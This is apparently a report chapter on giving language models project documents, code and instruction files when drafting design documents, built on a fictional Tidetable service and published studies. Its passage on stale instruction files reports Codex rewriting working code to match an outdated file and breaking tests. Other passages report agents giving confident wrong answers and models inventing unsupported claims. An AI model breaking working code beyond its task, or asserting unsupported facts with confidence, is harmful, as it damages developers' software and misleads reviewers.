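*ReCUBE* (2026) compared full loading with agent search on code. Hong, Ascoli and Choi removed the function bodies from one file of a real Python project and had a model rewrite them using the project's other files and documentation, which averaged 71,000 tokens. The table shows the share of 366 files that passed every test.

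| Model | Context window (tokens) | Everything in the prompt (%) | Agent with shell commands (%) | Agent with a dependency graph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small | 131,000 | 21.76 | 23.82 | 25.76 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 256,000 | 25.34 | 25.76 | 28.45 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 400,000 | 33.43 | 31.22 | 38.78 |

The plain agent helped the model with the smallest context window and slightly hurt the one with the largest. Each difference was about eight files, so chance may explain part of it. The dependency graph had a clearer effect. Agents that could use it to see which files call the missing functions did best on all three models.

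On a second set with up to 338,000 tokens of material, Devstral failed 39% of the full-loading tasks because the input was too long. Full loading also had an advantage in the main test that a team wouldn't have, since the researchers had divided the larger repositories by hand into self-contained parts. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) similarly reports that long-context models can match or beat retrieval on small, well-organised repositories, but that retrieval gains the advantage as repositories become larger and more complex.

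### Code questions: an index or a sub-agent

Some coding tools pass the searching to a sub-agent, a second agent that has its own context window and returns only a short report. This keeps long file listings out of the main agent's window. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) compares this design with an agent that searches a prepared index and reads files itself. Four models answered 720 questions about 15 Python repositories.

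The agent with the index answered 65.2% of questions correctly, and the one with the sub-agent 46.2%. Each correct answer cost \$0.32 with the index and \$0.74 with the sub-agent, counting every token at full price. Much of the average gap of 19 points comes from Gemini 3 Flash, which did 49.6 points better with the index. The other three models did 5.6 to 10.6 points better.

The two designs also failed for different reasons. With the index, 53.6% of failures occurred because the agent never found the right code. With the sub-agent, 41.8% of failures occurred in the hand-off, because the sub-agent's report was unusable or the main agent didn't use it properly. In 91% of those hand-off failures, the main agent still gave a confident answer, so the error would be hard to spot in a draft.

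The study didn't test an agent that searched the files itself without delegating, so it is mainly evidence against delegation. *ContextBench* (2026) tested five coding agents and found that simple shell commands retrieved much of the code the agents needed, while more elaborate designs didn't reliably do better. In *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026), Claude Code, Codex and two other agents did better with keyword search than with vector retrieval on 116 questions about chat histories. Those questions were about personal facts and dates, so the result may not apply to software projects.

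Keyword search depends on the query containing the right word. A search for "counter", for example, wouldn't find Tidetable's record about Redis. *GrepSeek* (2026) confirms this weakness for an agent trained to search by keyword.

Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues used fixed copies of the repositories, which favours indexing because the index never goes out of date. Building the indexes for all 15 repositories cost less than a dollar in total. Paying engineers to keep an index current as the code changes costs more.

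### Summaries for any purpose and summaries for one task

*Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a prepared index for answering questions about books. The researchers divided each book into chapters or similar pieces and had a model write a short description of each piece. The agent could read these descriptions and then choose which pieces to open.

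With a single book, the list made no difference to Codex running on GPT-5.4-mini, because the agent already searched the text for the names in the question. With 20 books, the lists raised the score on open questions from 0.26 to 0.46. The researchers also tried making each piece a separate entry, with all the descriptions always in the context. With one book, this never helped, and it cut one agent's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 0.91 to 0.64. One list with a line for each document therefore seems a sensible start for a software project.

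A general description can leave out exactly what a particular task needs. Theologitis, Light and colleagues (2026), in *Realize What Matters*, avoid this by writing summaries for one question at a time. Their system, R3Con, works in four steps:

1. A model reads each document together with the question and notes what the document contributes.
2. It reads each document again, this time with the notes on all the other documents, and writes a new note.
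3. It chooses a structure, such as a table, and fills it from the original documents.
4. An agent answers the question from the notes and the structure.

The second reading matters because a fact may seem irrelevant at first. While reading `adr-004.md` for a document on rate limiting, a model might ignore the ban on a second data store. The notes on `deploy.yaml` then show that two servers have to share a count, so the ban is relevant on the second reading.

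On CorpusQA, a set of questions that each draw on hundreds of documents, R3Con answered 70.6% correctly. RAPTOR, which prepares summaries without using the question, scored 12.1% with the same small model, and the best of the nine competing systems scored 50.8%. Without the notes from the first two steps, R3Con's score fell to 52.6%.

A strong agent can do without much of this preparation. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 received only a folder of documents and the question, and got 70% right. The whole test cost \$1,625, compared with \$439 for R3Con. CorpusQA and the book questions have definite answers, whereas a design document also requires judgement. These scores are therefore better evidence about finding facts than about writing.

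### Standing instruction files

Many repositories contain a file called `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, which coding agents load at the start of every session. It usually gives an overview of the project, the commands for building and testing it, and the team's conventions. Developers of coding agents recommend these files, but controlled tests have found little benefit so far.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python repositories. Context files written by the projects' developers raised the share of solved tasks by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Model-generated files lowered it by 2 points, which could also be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of file was statistically significant. Generated files increased costs by 23% on these tasks and by 20%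 on another 300 tasks from popular repositories.

The agents did follow the instructions. They used `uv`, a Python packaging tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But the overviews didn't help them reach the relevant code in fewer steps. The researchers recommend including only requirements that an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project.

A second experiment, reported in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026), also found no clear effect on correctness. Khatri gave two agents tasks from three repositories, with three attempts at each task in each condition.

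| Instructions supplied | Claude Code, tasks passed (%) | Codex, tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 58.8 |
| The whole file from the start | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Wiki pages to open when needed | 55.6 | 52.9 |

With at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Khatri estimates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a difference of 30 points. Khatri also examined attempts that had nearly passed and found that the agents had usually made a coding mistake that more knowledge of the project wouldn't have prevented.

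Instruction files may save time even where they don't improve the result. In one of Khatri's repositories, the instruction file included a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the whole suite less often and finished about 23% sooner, although this result is based on five tasks. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) also found shorter run times and fewer output tokens with instruction files.

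Generating the file with a model is convenient but loses information. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) compared generated instructions with the developers' own and found that the generated ones fully preserved the developers' intent in only 19.4% of cases. In another 19.4%, the instruction was missing.

Every experiment on whether such files help has used coding tasks. A line such as "run nothing besides PostgreSQL" could matter more in a design document, where the model has to choose between data stores, than in a small bug fix, but nobody seems to have tested this.

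### What compression leaves out

As an agent's context window fills up, a summary usually replaces the earlier text. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, this happened to one agent when it had used 60% of its 256,000-token window, about 154,000 tokens.

A model that condenses documents as it reads has to select details before later text shows which ones matter. Theologitis and colleagues illustrate this with *Dracula*, a novel told through letters, diaries and a ship's log, by asking how many people Dracula killed. MemAgent, a system that rewrites a single set of notes as it reads, recorded the disappearance of sailors from the ship. By the time it reached the evidence that Dracula had been on board, its notes no longer included the deaths. An agent working on Tidetable could lose part of ADR 4 in the same way. If it reads the record while writing about logins, its summary may keep "uses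 PostgreSQL" and omit the ban on anything else.

Separate notes are safer because the software doesn't compress them again each time the context window fills. OpenAI's Codex can keep such notes and can also search the earlier text, but searching only helps if the model detects that something may be missing.

Models have been poor at noticing missing text. Willison describes AbsenceBench, a test from June 2025 in which a model is given a text and a copy with some lines removed, and must identify what is missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40 out of 100 on code changes. Newer models may do much better, but relying on a model to check its own summary for omissions would be risky. A team can make sure the model always receives the most important constraints by copying them word for word into a short list, with the names of the files they came from, and adding the list to every request.

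### Documents first, the request last

In August 2024, Willison quoted Anthropic's advice to put long documents at the top of the prompt, above the instructions and the question. Anthropic also recommended enclosing each document in labelled tags and asking the model to copy out the relevant quotations before it answers. It reported that putting the question at the end improved response quality by "up to 30%" in its tests. That figure is the best case, and Anthropic has since replaced the models it tested.

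*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) still cites the advice on placement and notes that no controlled comparison had validated it. The same applies to a common recommendation to keep `CLAUDE.md` under about 300 lines. Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant effect of an instruction file's length.

The evidence that quotations help a model find facts dates from December 2023, when Claude 2.1 often failed to answer questions about a single sentence in a long text. Anthropic made it begin its answer with the words "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context", and its score rose from 27% to 98%. Current models rarely need this help to find a plainly stated fact, but quotations are still useful to a reviewer, who can use a text search to confirm that each one occurs in the named file.

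A sensible order for Tidetable would be a sentence about the overall task, then the documents with their file names, then the detailed request for one section. The opening sentence costs almost nothing and tells the model the subject before it reads the files. This order also allows caching.

### How prompt caching works

Before a model writes anything, it computes keys and values for every token of the input. Because of the causal mask, a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two requests begin with the same 500,000 tokens, the keys and values for those tokens are identical. With prompt caching, the service stores these keys and values after the first request and reuses them for the second at a lower price.

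The match has to start at the first token. If the instructions for each section come before the repository, the requests differ from the start, so the stored results cannot be reused. A date or request number at the top of the prompt has the same effect.

### The price of eight sections

Suppose a team sends a 500,000-token repository once for each of eight sections, as CIAO does with its smaller repositories, and each section is 4,000 tokens long. OpenAI's September price list for GPT-6 Astra charges \$10 per million input tokens and \$50 per million output tokens. Without caching, the cost is

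$$8 \times 0.5 \times \$10 + 8 \times 0.004 \times \$50 = \$40 + \$1.60 = \$41.60$$

OpenAI bills cache writes and reads at separate rates. If writing costs $w$ times the normal input price and reading costs $r$ times, the input for one write and seven reads costs

$$0.5 \times \$10 \times (w + 7r)$$

The table uses example values of $w = 1.25$ and $r = 0.1$, which a team should replace with the current rates for its model.

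| How the team runs the requests | Input | Input and output |
|---|---|---|
| Eight requests without caching | \$40.00 | \$41.60 |
| One request first, then seven that reuse the cache | \$9.75 | \$11.35 |
| Eight at once, each writing its own cache entry | \$50.00 | \$51.60 |
| One request for all eight sections | \$5.00 | \$6.60 |

Eight requests sent at once may gain nothing from caching, because the service creates a cache entry only after processing the input once. If all eight arrive before then, the service may process the repository eight times and charge the higher cache-writing price each time. The team should be able to avoid this by sending one request first and waiting for its answer to begin. The other seven can then run in parallel and reuse the entry, as long as the service hasn't deleted it.

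The single request is cheapest and lets the model use the earlier sections as it writes. But it requires one long answer, and quality may decline as an answer grows. A compromise is to request the sections one at a time in the same conversation. Each request then starts with all the earlier text, so the cache still works, and the model can avoid the repetition that some developers disliked in CIAO's documents.

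Providers may also add a surcharge for long requests. According to Willison, in March 2026 OpenAI charged more for GPT-5.4 requests above 272,000 tokens and Google charged more for Gemini 3.1 Pro requests above 200,000, while Anthropic had just dropped its surcharge for two models. A surcharge that doubled the input price would raise the uncached cost from \$40 to \$80.

Agents depend on caching even more, because they send the growing conversation again at every step. If an agent adds 5,000 tokens in each of 40 steps, its context reaches only 200,000 tokens, but the total input is

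$$5{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 40) = 4.1 \text{ million tokens}$$

This would cost \$41 without caching, slightly more than sending the whole repository eight times. At the assumed cache rates, it would cost about \$6.40. Selecting the material carefully saves just as much, since eight requests with 50,000 tokens each would cost \$4 in input even without a cache.

### Assembling the material for one design document

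No experiment has tested a complete procedure for design documents. The one below combines the results above with the price calculation.

1. **List the questions the document has to answer.** For Tidetable, these include where the counters will go and how the service identifies a client. Use each question as a separate search, in several wordings, because both keyword search and retrieval can miss a passage that uses other terms.
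2. **Start with the documents that contain requirements and decisions.** Include the specification of the affected part and the three to five most recent ADRs, which did as well as the full history in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues. Then add any older ADR that the searches find.
3. **Count the tokens of the relevant code.** If it fits comfortably, load all of it, as this worked about as well as a plain agent in ReCUBE. Leave out old copies and unused examples, because near-matches can mislead a model.
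4. **If the code doesn't fit, use an agent with both file search and an index.** Gawde and colleagues found more documentation errors with the two together than with file search alone. A dependency graph is worth adding if one is available, given its results in ReCUBE.
5. **Have a model read the remaining documents with the task in hand.** It should note what each one contributes and then go through them again with all the notes, as R3Con does. A cheaper model may be good enough for this step.
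6. **Put the original passages in the request.** Summaries and sub-agents' reports are useful for finding a passage, but Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues found that errors in the hand-off usually led to confident wrong answers.
7. **Take only the unusual rules from `AGENTS.md`.** Agents followed specific instructions in the tests, although the extra work this caused raised the cost. General overviews didn't help them find the relevant code sooner.
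8. **Put the labelled documents first and the request last, and ask for quotations with file names.** The evidence that this order improves the text is weak, but caching requires the shared material to come first.
9. **Write the sections in sequence, or send one request before the others.** At the example rates, this reduces the input cost for a 500,000-token repository from \$40 to about \$10.

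## When documents are outdated, contradictory or ignored

Well-chosen documents can still lead to a wrong draft. Two of them may disagree, the model may rely on what it learned in training instead of the documents, or a needed fact may be missing and the model may make it up.

### An old specification and newer code

Suppose that according to Tidetable's `api.md` each client has one key, but the code accepts two keys for the same client. A draft based on `api.md` would limit each key to 60 requests a minute, so a client with two keys could make 120. Either of these histories could have produced the two files:

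- The team began to allow two keys so that clients could replace an old one without an interruption, and nobody updated `api.md`. The code is right, and the limiter should count requests by client.
- The code should switch off the old key when a client gets a new one, but a bug leaves it active. The specification is right. The team should fix the bug and can then count requests by key.

When the code and the specification disagree, the code shows what runs and the specification shows what somebody intended when they wrote it. Trusting the newer file wouldn't help, because the code could be newer whether it contains a bug or the specification is outdated. To write a useful draft, the model would name both files, describe the disagreement and ask the team which behaviour it wants.

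How often a document disagrees with the code depends on the kind of statement. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and similar instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects. They estimate that 2.2% of 41,090 references to files and folders were errors, compared with 3.5% in READMEs, the introductory files that developers write for people. The instruction files also contained 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which others. The code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) when developers wrote them, and nearly all 33 stayed broken.

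Rules in project documentation often describe the architecture a team wants. If a file forbids an old library because the team is replacing it, the code may still use that library in many places. A design document then needs to include the library in its description of the present system and account for the planned replacement in its proposal.

### What agents do with outdated instructions

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file prescribed one convention and the existing code used another. For example, the file might require printed messages where the code wrote to a log. Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running on GPT-6 Sol, added a feature to each project. The agents followed the file's convention in 90.1% of their choices and the code's in 4.2%.

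Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only two of 80 runs. In 20 runs it changed working code to fit the file, which broke the original tests in 17 of them.

Xu and Wu attribute this to how the text reaches the model. The agent software passes the instruction file to the model as an instruction, but passes code as the output of a tool that opens files. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions, which protects agents from commands hidden in web pages. As a side effect, an outdated description of the code outranks the code itself. If a team pastes a specification and source files into the same request, both reach the model the same way, so this training may not make it favor either one.

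The researchers then added a sentence to the user's own instructions telling the agents to follow the existing code wherever the documentation disagreed with it, and to report each disagreement. This raised the share of choices that matched the code to 91.4%. But the documentation was the outdated source in all 40 projects. If the code is wrong instead, as it would be if Tidetable's second key is a bug, the same instruction would build the bug into the design. Asking the agents to report disagreements is useful whichever source is wrong.

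An outdated path does less harm than an outdated convention, because a coding agent usually gets an error when it tries the path. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues had agents fix 22 bugs in three real projects. They tested each project with one outdated line in the instruction file, with that line corrected, and with it removed. The agents fixed nearly every bug in all three conditions.

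The outdated line still caused extra work. One project had moved a test folder, but its documentation file still gave the old location. In 19 of 40 runs with that line, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its fix ran no tests, although the command appeared to succeed. Sonnet needed about two more tool calls per run with the outdated line than with the corrected one. No agent corrected the file, so later sessions would run into the same problem.

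*Codified Context* (2026) describes a case in which a specification still referred to data fields that developers had replaced, and an agent connected new calculations to the old code. The result looked correct until testing. A model that only reads files and writes a document gets no error when a file is outdated, so the same mistake in a design document could go unnoticed until someone builds the system.

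### When the document contradicts the model's training

Researchers call a clash between a supplied document and what a model learned in training a context-memory conflict. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from contradictions between supplied passages and from inconsistencies within what the model learned. Public software libraries are a likely source of context-memory conflicts, because a model's training data may include thousands of programs that use the old version of a function.

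*When LLMs Lag Behind* tested 11 models on 270 changes to Python libraries, all released after the models' training data ended. Given only a short description of a change, the models tried to use the new version in 74.6% of cases. Adding the full documentation raised this to 92.9%, but a third of those attempts didn't run. Attempts to use existing functions whose name, return type or parameters had changed failed most often, with only 58.2% running.

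The researchers also had the models reason before writing and then check their own code for outdated or invented parts. This raised the share of runnable attempts from 66.4% to about 74%. Even so, 195 of the 2,970 programs ignored the change. The researchers classified only about 32 of those as simply using the old version. Far more common, at about 200 cases, were calls to the new version with wrong parameters.

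All of these models are obsolete. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested newer ones on 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film. Each question came with a sentence that confidently gave a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered from memory before receiving the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%.

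Models were more likely to keep their own answer for well-known facts. After answering from memory, Llama 4 Maverick switched to the supplied answer for 84.6% of the most obscure facts but 53.8% of the most famous ones. The wording of the request also affected the models' answers. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed the supplied sentence between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

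This is a reason for teams to supply the documents before the model writes anything. If a team asks for a draft first and pastes in the specification afterwards, the model has to contradict its own earlier text. The experiment used one-line questions, so the effect on a long draft could be larger or smaller.

Because the supplied sentences were false, a score of 99% means the model accepted nearly every error. A model that readily accepts a new specification will probably accept an outdated one as readily.

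### Statements that no document supports

Project files always have gaps. Tidetable's files contain no traffic figures, and some teams' ADRs contain only a link to a wiki page that the model may be unable to open. A model may fill such a gap with a plausible statement even when it is told not to use outside knowledge.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions, summaries and rewriting tasks based on documents of up to 32,000 tokens. An answer failed if it made a claim the document didn't support or was too vague to meet the request. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed on 74.2% of the tasks, GPT-5 on 69.6% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 62.1%.

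These figures are for whole answers, so the error rate per claim is much lower. If each answer made 20 independent claims, a pass rate of 74.2% would mean about 1.5% of claims were unsupported, since $0.985^{20} \approx 0.74$.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, a model that learns from examples of errors marked by people and judges summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports rates of unsupported output ranging from 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.7% for Qwen2.5-72B.

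*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that in tests of 35 open models, run around Christmas 2025, the rate of fabrication rose steeply with input length. At 200,000 tokens, the rate was at least 10% for every model.

Newer models may do better, but some have scored lower than their predecessors on the test by Cheng and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, well below GPT-5.

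### Whether models notice that something is missing

Another part of the FACTS test is more relevant to this question. Models searched the web for answers to 1,884 difficult questions, and a judge marked each response as right, wrong or declined. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Correct (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) | Share of failures in which the model declined (%) |
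|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8 | 4.4 | 11.8 | 27 |
| GPT-5 | 77.7 | 9.1 | 13.2 | 41 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.2 | 16.9 | 9.9 | 63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.6 | 3.7 | 31.7 | 10 |

Gemini 3 Pro found the most answers, but when it failed, it usually gave a wrong answer. Claude Opus 4.5 found fewer and declined to answer more often. Finding information and recognising that it is missing therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

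A team could test its model by removing an important file, such as `adr-004.md`, and asking it to draft the design document again. In a good draft, the model would list the choice of data store as an open question rather than propose Redis without comment.

### Four checks on a draft

In the first check, before writing a section, the model copies out passages to use and names the source file for each. A script rejects any quotation that isn't in the named file, and the model writes the section from the remaining quotations. This catches invented passages but not accurate quotations from an outdated file. It also misses relevant passages that the model didn't copy.

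Next, the model marks every claim in the draft with a source or a label. A fact about the present system gets a file and line number, a new idea is labelled "proposal", and anything else is labelled "assumption". "We chose 60 requests a minute based on current traffic" has no file to cite, so it would be labelled an assumption and the team would see that somebody has to confirm it. But a model can cite a real line that doesn't support the claim, so a reviewer still has to check the references.

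A script can then look up every file, function and setting named in the draft. This takes little effort but produces false alarms. Ghimire and Damian couldn't find about 5% of the paths in instruction files, yet fewer than half of those were real errors. A design document adds more false alarms because it names files that the team hasn't created yet, although the "proposal" labels should help with those. The script also can't check whether a description is correct. If the draft describes a function as deleting old keys when it only hides them, the script will find the function and report no problem.

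The last check uses a second model to look for contradictions between the draft and the project. In Yang, Simoulin and colleagues' *DocAgent*, a separate Verifier agent works alongside the agent that writes the text, so the writer isn't the only judge of its own work. Baek, Krampf and Pradel (2026), in *READU*, describe a tool that makes the search more specific. Each time a developer records a change, it goes through these steps:

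1. A filter discards changes that are unlikely to make any documentation wrong.
2. One agent compares the documentation with the code, while another compares it with outside facts, such as the current version of a library.
3. For each problem, the agent has to give both the wrong statement and the fact that contradicts it.
4. Another model rejects weak or duplicate reports, and an agent then drafts a correction for each of the rest.

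READU found 244 real errors and raised about 80 false alarms across 6,000 changes to six well-known projects. It correctly fixed 217 of the errors. In one case, Linux developers had renamed a field from `mmap` to `mmap_prepare`. One mention of `mmap` in the documentation was now wrong, but another was still right because it referred to a general operation with the same name. A simple search for names couldn't have distinguished the two. Baek and colleagues didn't measure how many errors READU missed.

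Results from the FACTS test suggest that a model judge can miss many unsupported claims. Cheng and colleagues compared their judges with human ratings of 320 answers. By their published rates, people marked 68 answers as containing unsupported claims. GPT-5 caught 46 of these but also rejected 69 of the other 252 answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and rejected 42 of the others. The judges had to assess whole answers, which may be harder than comparing one statement with one fact.

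### Fujitsu's automated design review

In *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025), Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues studied this kind of checking at Fujitsu. Working with experienced engineers, they listed 11 things reviewers look for in a design document and judged which of them general models could handle. These included whether the text is clear, whether it agrees with related documents and whether it covers what earlier documents require.

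They left other questions to experts, because the models lacked the necessary knowledge of the system and its field:

- Can the team build and maintain the design?
- Does it follow the common specifications?
- Is it consistent across the entire system?

Experts also still did at least some of the checking that the design met its functional requirements (what the system must do) and non-functional requirements (how fast or secure it must be).

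The experiments tested only whether documents agreed with each other. The researchers took pairs of short spreadsheet documents from the design of a banking system and planted two errors in one document of each pair, for example by changing the identifier `execute` to `execution`. GPT-4o found 53% of the planted errors when it received the spreadsheets as plain rows of values, and 96% when it first converted them to text with clear headings.

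Document length was the main obstacle to finding errors. GPT-4o found 89% of the errors in documents of 4,000 to 5,000 Japanese characters, but only 47% in those of 5,000 to 6,000 and 33% in those of 6,000 to 7,000. In a car industry trial, nearly 70% of design documents had more than 5,000 characters.

That limit is very probably out of date, since leading models can now reproduce a single item from an input of half a million tokens. The division of work between models and experts may have shifted too, but Fujitsu tested none of the harder questions, so we can't tell from its results how much.

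### Why rationale needs a person

None of Fujitsu's 11 checks tests whether the stated reason for a decision is the real one, and the four checks on a draft can't establish it either. If the real reason was never recorded, the model has nothing to quote, a script has no name to look up, and a second model has no fact to contradict the stated one. At best, the reason can be labelled as an assumption.

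Even an accurate quotation shows only the reason somebody wrote down. `adr-004.md` gives lack of time as its reason, but if Tidetable's team has since hired a database specialist, that reason no longer applies, even though no file in the repository has changed. Often only someone on the project would know this. A team can check quickly by sending the sentences that give reasons to the people who made the decisions.

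### Keeping the document current

Documents become outdated as the code changes. *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports outdated references to code in the instruction files of 23.0% of 356 repositories. Ghimire and Damian found that developers fixed 61% of outdated file and folder references, mostly in the same commit that changed the code.

This suggests checking documents at every commit, while the developer still remembers the change. READU does this in under a minute and for less than a cent per commit, on average. *Codified Context* describes a simpler method, in which a script warns the agent at the start of a session if source files have changed but the matching specification hasn't. Such a warning could have revealed Tidetable's two-key problem early, if the team had added the second key on purpose. It would also appear after many changes that don't affect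 the specification.

A change in one file can also make the documentation for other files wrong. If Tidetable changes the function that reads a client's key, the page on the rate limiter may need an update, because the limiter calls that function. *RepoDoc* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a map of how the parts of a repository are connected. After a change, it follows the connections in both directions and rewrites only the affected documentation.

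On 24 repositories in eight programming languages, RepoDoc cut the time for a documentation update by 73% and the tokens by 77% compared with existing systems. The two main systems compared were RepoAgent and CodeWiki, according to AI Exploration Journey's newsletter article *RepoDoc* (2026). RepoDoc's update recall, the share of code changes that reached the documentation, was 10.2% higher. Recall matters more than the savings, because a fast update that misses a page leaves it wrong. But the comparison doesn't show how many necessary changes RepoDoc missed.

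*CODENS* (2026) presents a system that works from pull requests instead and adds each one to a record of what the code does and what it is for. This could preserve some of the reasons developers give for proposed changes, if they give any.

All of these systems maintain descriptions of existing code, whereas a design document also contains plans and reasons. If Tidetable moved its counters out of PostgreSQL, an automatic update could describe the new data store correctly but make up a reason for the move. It would be safer to let the system update the descriptions of structure and behaviour, and have a team member write a new ADR to replace the old one.
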